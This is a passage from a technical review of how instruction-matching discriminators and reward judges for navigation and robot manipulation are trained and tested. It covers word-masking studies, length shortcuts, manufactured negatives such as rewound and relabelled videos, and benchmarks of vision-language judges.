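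| Change to the instruction | Share of words | VLN-BERT | Airbert | Recurrent-VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns masked | 28% | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| Object words masked | 10% | 50.4% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| Verbs masked | 12% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Spatial words masked | 13% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 49.6% |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 7% | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

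Hahn and colleagues didn't mask random words for comparison, so the large effect of masking nouns could partly reflect how many nouns there are. But object words, verbs and spatial words make up similar shares of the text, and only masking the object words affects the rankers much. Swapping "left" and "right" lowers the agent's score by 16 points, while VLN-BERT succeeds on four more instructions after the swap.

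Hahn and colleagues checked whether direction words might be redundant because the buildings leave no choice of turn. They found that 92.9% of the turns in new houses had at least one alternative, though the alternative could be straight ahead. They also counted exits in the building rather than candidate paths. This matters because a ranker can follow a false "right" only if the beam search has proposed a path that turns right.

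The result seems to conflict with the altered-instruction test in *Airbert*, where VLN-BERT did better than chance at picking the original instruction over versions with left and right swapped. The discrepancy may arise because that test compares several instructions for one path, while route selection compares several paths for one instruction. A model that prefers natural wording would do well on the *Airbert* test, but in route selection that preference would raise or lower all the paths' scores together without changing their ranking. Alternatively, VLN-BERT may use the turns but count them too little to outweigh the nouns.

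Hahn and colleagues also hid one whole input at a time. VLN-BERT still succeeded 30.2% of the time without the instruction and 26.5% without the images, which they attribute to bias in the data. The figure without the instruction is a path-only baseline, but it is hard to interpret because the candidate paths came from a follower that did receive the instruction. A random pick from those candidates might succeed fairly often, and they don't report how often. Their random agent, which succeeds 13% of the time, isn't the right comparison because it walks in a random direction instead of picking from the candidates.

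They then tried three changes to VLN-BERT's training:

| Training | Intact instructions | "Left" and "right" exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 56.1% |
| With shuffled paths as negatives | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| With shuffled paths, plus practice at filling in masked spatial words | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| With extra instructions made up mostly of directions | 54.5% | 54.0% |

Shuffled paths made the ranker somewhat more sensitive to direction words, which is plausible because shuffling the viewpoints also changes where the path turns. The direction-heavy instructions made almost no difference. The model saw them only in an earlier training stage, where it filled in missing words and image regions, so it never had to use them to rank paths.

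These gains come from single training runs. The standard model's success rate is 3.4 points below the published figure, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to different hardware and drivers. They used the same hardware for all four models, but a gain of about three points still needs to be replicated. Even the most sensitive ranker lost only 3.2 points when they swapped left and right, a fifth of what the agent lost.

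### Agents without photographs

Two other masking studies tested only agents, so their results only suggest what a discriminator may do. The difference between VLN-BERT and Recurrent-VLN-BERT is a good reason not to assume that agents and discriminators use the same cues.

*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) trained two agents with all image features set to zero. The agents still received the instruction and the directions they could move in.

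| Agent and training method | Familiar houses, with images | Familiar houses, without | New houses, with images | New houses, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, own moves | 53.3% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Speaker-Follower, correct moves | 40.4% | 34.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-Monitoring, own moves | 62.8% | 36.1% | 40.5% | 39.7% |
| Self-Monitoring, correct moves | 44.0% | 34.3% | 32.8% | 32.2% |

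("Own moves" means the agent acted on its own predictions during training, and "correct moves" means it followed the true path.) Images helped a lot in familiar houses but little or not at all in new ones. Hu and colleagues explain that the layout is often enough to work out where to go. If there is only one place to turn left, an agent can follow "turn left at the couch" without seeing the couch.

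The images did help, though. Combining an agent that used images with one that didn't gave a success rate of 46.9% in new houses, compared with 43.5% for two agents with images and 41.0% for two without. Each kind must have succeeded on some instructions where the other failed.

A discriminator that receives headings, like the 2021 model, could in principle score many pairs by comparing the turns with the direction words. Setting its image features to zero while keeping the headings would test this. If its AUC barely changed, the photographs would contribute little to its performance. The rankers in *Which way is 'right'?* have the opposite weakness, so a discriminator needs both this test and one that masks direction words.

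*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) masked words in the instructions given to nine trained agents and included the random control that Hahn and colleagues left out. The table gives the relative change in success rate for the four agents tested on R2R.

| Agent | Object words masked | As many random words | Direction words masked | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
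| EnvDrop | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent-VLN-BERT | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |

Masking object words hurts EnvDrop far more than masking direction words, but R2R has nearly three times as many object words, and masking random words instead does almost as much damage. Compared with random-word controls, masking object words lowers EnvDrop's score by 5 extra points, and masking direction words lowers it by 12. For the other three agents, the two kinds of word matter about equally.

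Masking random words isn't a neutral control either, because random masks also hit object and direction words. For ARC, a street-navigation agent, masking object words lowered task completion by 36%, while masking the same number of random words lowered it by 55%. ARC relied mostly on direction words, and masking those lowered task completion by 90%.

Zhu and colleagues also hid objects in the photographs. An agent that looks for the dining table named in its instruction should do much worse when a blank patch covers the table than when it covers another object. For the six indoor agents, hiding the named objects lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points more than hiding random ones, while masking the object words in the text cut success by 20% to 48%. They therefore doubt that the agents match words to objects reliably, although an agent might still recognize a dining room with its table covered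 from the chairs and lamp.

This test would suit discriminators well. Covering the table should lower the score of an instruction that mentions it and barely change the score of one that doesn't.

### Path length

A model could use length to separate matches from mismatches in two ways. If a negative had a length that no true path has, the model could reject it without the instruction. The model could also compare the two lengths and reject a short path paired with a long instruction, without recognising any rooms.

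Path length alone doesn't reveal a substituted path, because each one is a true path for some other instruction. A model can still compare the path's length with the instruction's. This comparison is less useful in R2R, where all paths have four to six steps and the instructions vary a lot in detail, so word count is a poor guide to step count.

Both discriminator studies match the length of random walks to that of true paths, exactly in 2019 and to within one step in 2021. Under the 2021 rule, length can still identify some of the walks. Suppose true paths have four, five or six steps equally often, and walks are equally likely to be one step shorter, the same length or one step longer. Two ninths of the walks then have three or seven steps, which no true path has. A scorer that rejected only those walks and gave everything else the same score would have an AUC of 2/9 × 100% + 7/9 × 50%,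 or 61%.

Matching the number of steps exactly would close that gap, but the distance between start and end would still be a clue. A true R2R path is a shortest route, so it usually ends farther from its start than a random walk with the same number of steps.

In the trials with people, wording edits changed the average instruction length only slightly. Intact instructions averaged 54.1 words, phrase-swapped ones 52.0, direction-swapped ones 54.8 and entity-swapped ones 55.1. Individual instructions may have changed more, since a phrase swap can delete a clause from one instruction and repeat a clause in another, and these changes offset each other in the average.

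None of these navigation studies appears to report how well length alone separates positives from negatives, so the case for a length shortcut rests on reasoning about how the pairs were built. The shortcut would be easy to measure by training a classifier on only the number of steps, the distance covered and the number of words, then comparing the full discriminator's AUC on negatives that match the positives in length and negatives that don't. The AUC would fall to 50% on the matched negatives if length were the discriminator's only cue, and should stay about the same if length didn't matter, provided the two sets were equally hard in other respects.

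## Recent judges of robot manipulation videos

Since 2025, several groups have built discriminators for robot arms. The trajectory is a video of the robot, the instruction is something like "put the orange cup on the red plate", and the score is often used as a reward for training the robot by trial and error. Like R2R, robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so researchers have to create mismatched pairs here too.

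If the instruction is only to put a cup on a plate, a judge can check just the last frame. In navigation, checking only the last room was a shortcut because the instruction described a route. The last frame is also not enough for manipulation when the instruction constrains the manner or order, as in "wipe the plate before you put the cup on it".

### Videos played backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that estimates after each frame how much of the task is done. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so it rises steadily to 1. They also added two kinds of negative example.

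One negative is a video of another task, with a target of 0 throughout. That video is a good demonstration of its own instruction, so a model can't reject it without reading the text. But the scene and objects don't have to stay the same. Four fifths of each batch comes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of demonstrations from many laboratories and robots, so a model can often reject the unrelated video just because it shows none of the objects in the instruction.

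The other is a rewound video. For example, a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might play forwards to frame 6 and then backwards to frame 3. The target rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and falls back to 0.3, and the robot appears to grasp the cup and then drop it. The scene, objects and instruction stay the same, while the direction of motion and the last frame change.

Rewinding removes a shortcut based on elapsed time. In ordinary demonstrations progress always rises, so a model could do well by counting frames and ignoring what they show. But the last frame is still enough to predict progress. Frame 4 has a target of 0.4 whether the video is running forward or backward, so a model can fit the whole rewound video by judging each frame separately. This works for picking up a cup, but if the robot has to wipe a plate before putting a cup on it, the last frame may not show whether it wiped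 the plate.

The ablations compare several versions of the model on new simulated tasks. "Ranking of attempts" is the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The other two columns give the rank correlation between score and time in successful videos, one with the original instructions and the other with a mix of original and reworded ones.

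| Version | Ranking of attempts | Successful videos | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| No rewound videos | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| No machine-written rewordings in training | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Position marker on every frame, not only the first | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The attempts came from policies at various stages of training, so nobody designed the failures, and rewinding also helped with them. With three ranks per task, swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. One extra swap in half of the 17 tasks would therefore cause about the same drop as the one from 0.82 to 0.56.

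The last row shows the elapsed-time shortcut. Giving the model the position of every frame improves its scores on successful videos, where progress increases with time, but worsens its ranking of attempts when some of them failed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this version learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

None of the ablations removes the mismatched videos, so the results don't show what those contribute.

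### New instructions for successful videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two models to grade a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and makes negatives in two ways.

Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes a successful video and plans commands that it would satisfy only partly or not at all. A small language model writes one command for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks them. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" might count as partial success and "clean the pot on the stove" as no success.

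Clipping keeps the instruction but cuts the video at a fixed fraction of its length, so that, for example, it ends with a pepper still in the gripper.

| Negative | Scene and objects | Motion | Last frame | Instruction | Cheapest cue that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video (*ReWiND*) | changed | changed | changed | same | a named object that isn't there |
| Rewound video (*ReWiND*) | same | runs back | earlier state | same | last frame |
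| Relabelled video (*RoboReward*) | same | same | same | changed | whether the named object moved; perhaps the wording |
| Clipped video (*RoboReward*) | same | cut short | earlier state | same | last frame |

The last column is again an interpretation of how the pairs are built. For clipped videos, a judge may not need the instruction, because an arm that stops in mid-air looks unfinished whatever the task was. A baseline given only the video would show how well a judge can do without the instruction.

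That baseline fails on relabelled pairs, since the same video also appears with a grade of 5. A text-only baseline might do better, because a language model wrote all the relabelled commands. This cue is weakened because the same model corrected the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, and because those originals also appear with low grades when the video is clipped.

The object named in the command is a stronger cue. The prompt for planning the commands suggests a different object for grade 1 but requires the original main object for grades 3 and 4. A judge could therefore separate grade 1 from the higher grades by checking whether the robot moved the named object. To tell grades 3, 4 and 5 apart, it would have to check where the object went and how it ended up.

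Under the grading rule, the models that plan and write the commands must "judge only the final state", so the endpoint largely determines the label, as with VLN-BERT's candidate paths. How the robot reaches that state can still matter somewhat, because the checking prompt includes a warning against treating sliding an object as picking it up.

Lee and colleagues ran two ablations with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are average errors in grades, so lower is better. The overall figure averages the results from the benchmark's datasets. One of them, RoboArena, contains natural successes and failures that people graded. The last row shows the same base model without any of this training.

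| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without clipping makes the model slightly worse overall than the untrained one, and training without either kind of negative makes it much worse. In the second case, every training video outside RoboArena has a grade of 5. RoboArena uses a single type of robot, so the model could learn that videos of other robots always show success.

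The manufactured negatives made no measurable difference on natural failures. The overall gain comes from test sets whose low-graded examples Lee and colleagues produced by the same relabelling and clipping, though a person checked every test example. This resembles the navigation results, where being better at detecting edits often did not improve scores on real instructions. The evidence here is weaker, however, because all three training mixtures included natural failures from RoboArena. Training a model without those failures would show whether manufactured negatives can replace them.

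No run removes only relabelling, and the results aren't broken down by type of negative. The drop from 1.450 to 1.075 suggests that relabelling helps when there is no clipping, but it doesn't show how much relabelling adds to the full mixture.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, gave useful rewards for training a robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the rates reached 75% and 90%. Each rate is based on 20 trials, and neither task tests whether the model can tell one drawer from another.

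### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) later ran that test in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and had two judges score its attempts: the larger RoboReward model and Robometer. Robometer was trained on rewound videos and on videos of a robot correctly doing a different task from the one instructed, with the wrong-task videos scored as zero progress (*Robometer*, 2026).

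Robometer seemed accurate, with an AUC of 85.0% for successes against all failures. For successes against attempts that opened the upper drawer instead, its AUC was only 53.9%. The pooled figure hides this because wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures. The rest mostly achieved little and were easy to reject, with an AUC of about 91%:

$$0.17 \times 53.9\% + 0.83 \times 91.4\% \approx 85.0\%$$

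When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether the robot opened a drawer, but it didn't compare the video with the instruction closely enough to check which drawer. The last-frame shortcut can't explain this failure, because the last frame shows which drawer is open. The navigation rankers had a similar weakness, since their rankings barely depended on "left" and "right".

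Training the robot on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on RoboReward's scores raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. When the reward was the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

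A judge can cause this without preferring the wrong drawer. Suppose training maximises the average score $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the original behaviour. The share of attempts with outcome $c$ then changes from $p_0(c)$ to $p_\beta(c)$, and for a strong penalty

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, and attempts that achieved nothing became rarer.

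In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a slightly different red cube alone. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one particular position, whichever cube it was. When the wrong cube was there, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes changed places, wrong stacks disappeared, so a test with only the second arrangement would have missed this bias.

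Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on hard negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene. RoboReward's relabelling could produce such pairs by keeping the video of the middle drawer and changing the instruction to "open the upper drawer". But its checking step may have discarded many of them, because the checker's prompt requires it to reject commands that name the wrong main object, even though the grading rule in the same prompt gives a wrong object a grade of 1. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

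A fix that needs no new negatives also worked in simulation. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores left these failures about as common as before and raised success by 14.1 points.

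### General-purpose models as judges

A large, general-purpose vision-language model can also grade robot videos without special training. On RoboReward's benchmark, GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models, with an error of 0.691 against 0.665 for the larger RoboReward model. The comparison probably favours GPT-5 mini, because it helped write the benchmark's relabelled commands and checked the grades before people saw them. The bigger GPT-5, which did neither, had an error of 0.811.

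The usual test of whether such judges use the instruction is to score every video with every instruction. *TOPReward* (2026) computes the score from the probability that an untrained vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. With 20 tasks, this method gave the matching instruction 42.0% of the total score, compared with 14.9% for Robometer and 5% by chance. *RynnValue* (2026) uses a similar test and reports a margin of 0.79 for its own model and 0.67 for the best competitor.

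Most negatives in these grids are easy, because the wrong instructions come from other tasks and often name other objects. The matches' share of the total score can also be misleading. If it is calculated directly from the scores, a judge that gave each match 0.9 and each mismatch 0.27 would have a share of only 14.9%, even though it ranked the right instruction first every time.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, built harder tests with 35 tasks. One test keeps a successful video fixed and changes the object, action, placement or a constraint in the instruction. The judge passes if its score rises more from the start of the video to the end under the true instruction than under any altered one. Using the rise helps cancel any general preference for natural wording, because that preference would affect the start and end scores alike.

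Another test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards. It averages two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second. A judge that only counted time would get 1 and −1, for an average of 0, even though it would score perfectly on ordinary playback. A judge that looked only at the current frame could still get 1. To detect that shortcut, Liu and colleagues use long tasks in which similar-looking scenes recur after different amounts of work. A judge can do well on those tasks just by counting time, so both tests are needed to detect the two shortcuts.

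| Judge | Task state | Progress over time | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora (trained for robots) | 71.9 | 81.4 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.3 | 90.0 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.8 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5 | 66.9 | −2.2 |
| Robometer 4B | 40.4 | 52.9 | 5.3 |
| RynnValue 4B | 58.4 | 43.4 | −13.3 |
| TOPReward 8B | 26.8 | 22.8 | −6.5 |

The scores can fall below zero. Each column combines several tests, so the task-state scores don't separately measure how well a judge handles altered instructions. Still, the ranking differs from the one in the grids, with Robometer well ahead of TOPReward here. GPT-6.1 Sol follows progress best but is only in the middle on task state, so a judge can be better at tracking how far a task has advanced than at telling whether it is the right task. All the judges do poorly on failure and recovery, which includes telling a successful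 correction from an attempted one.

RoboReward's larger model scored −9.5 on task state. This may be partly because it was trained to grade finished attempts on a five-point scale, and two of the task-state tests give no credit for ties.

Harmless rewording can also change a judge's verdict. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the video fixed and varies only the phrasing of the goal. Some vision-language judges scored the same behaviour as a failure under one phrasing and a success under another. Harmless edits test caption models for this kind of oversensitivity. *ReWiND* applies a version of the remedy by pairing new phrasings with the same video and the same target.

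Natural failures remain difficult even for the best judges. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. This fits the pattern that training helps with the kind of failure it uses and not with others, but the comparison doesn't separate the models by how their negatives were made. Performance depended more on the kind of evidence than on the robot or the task. Judges did well when an object visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are in contact.
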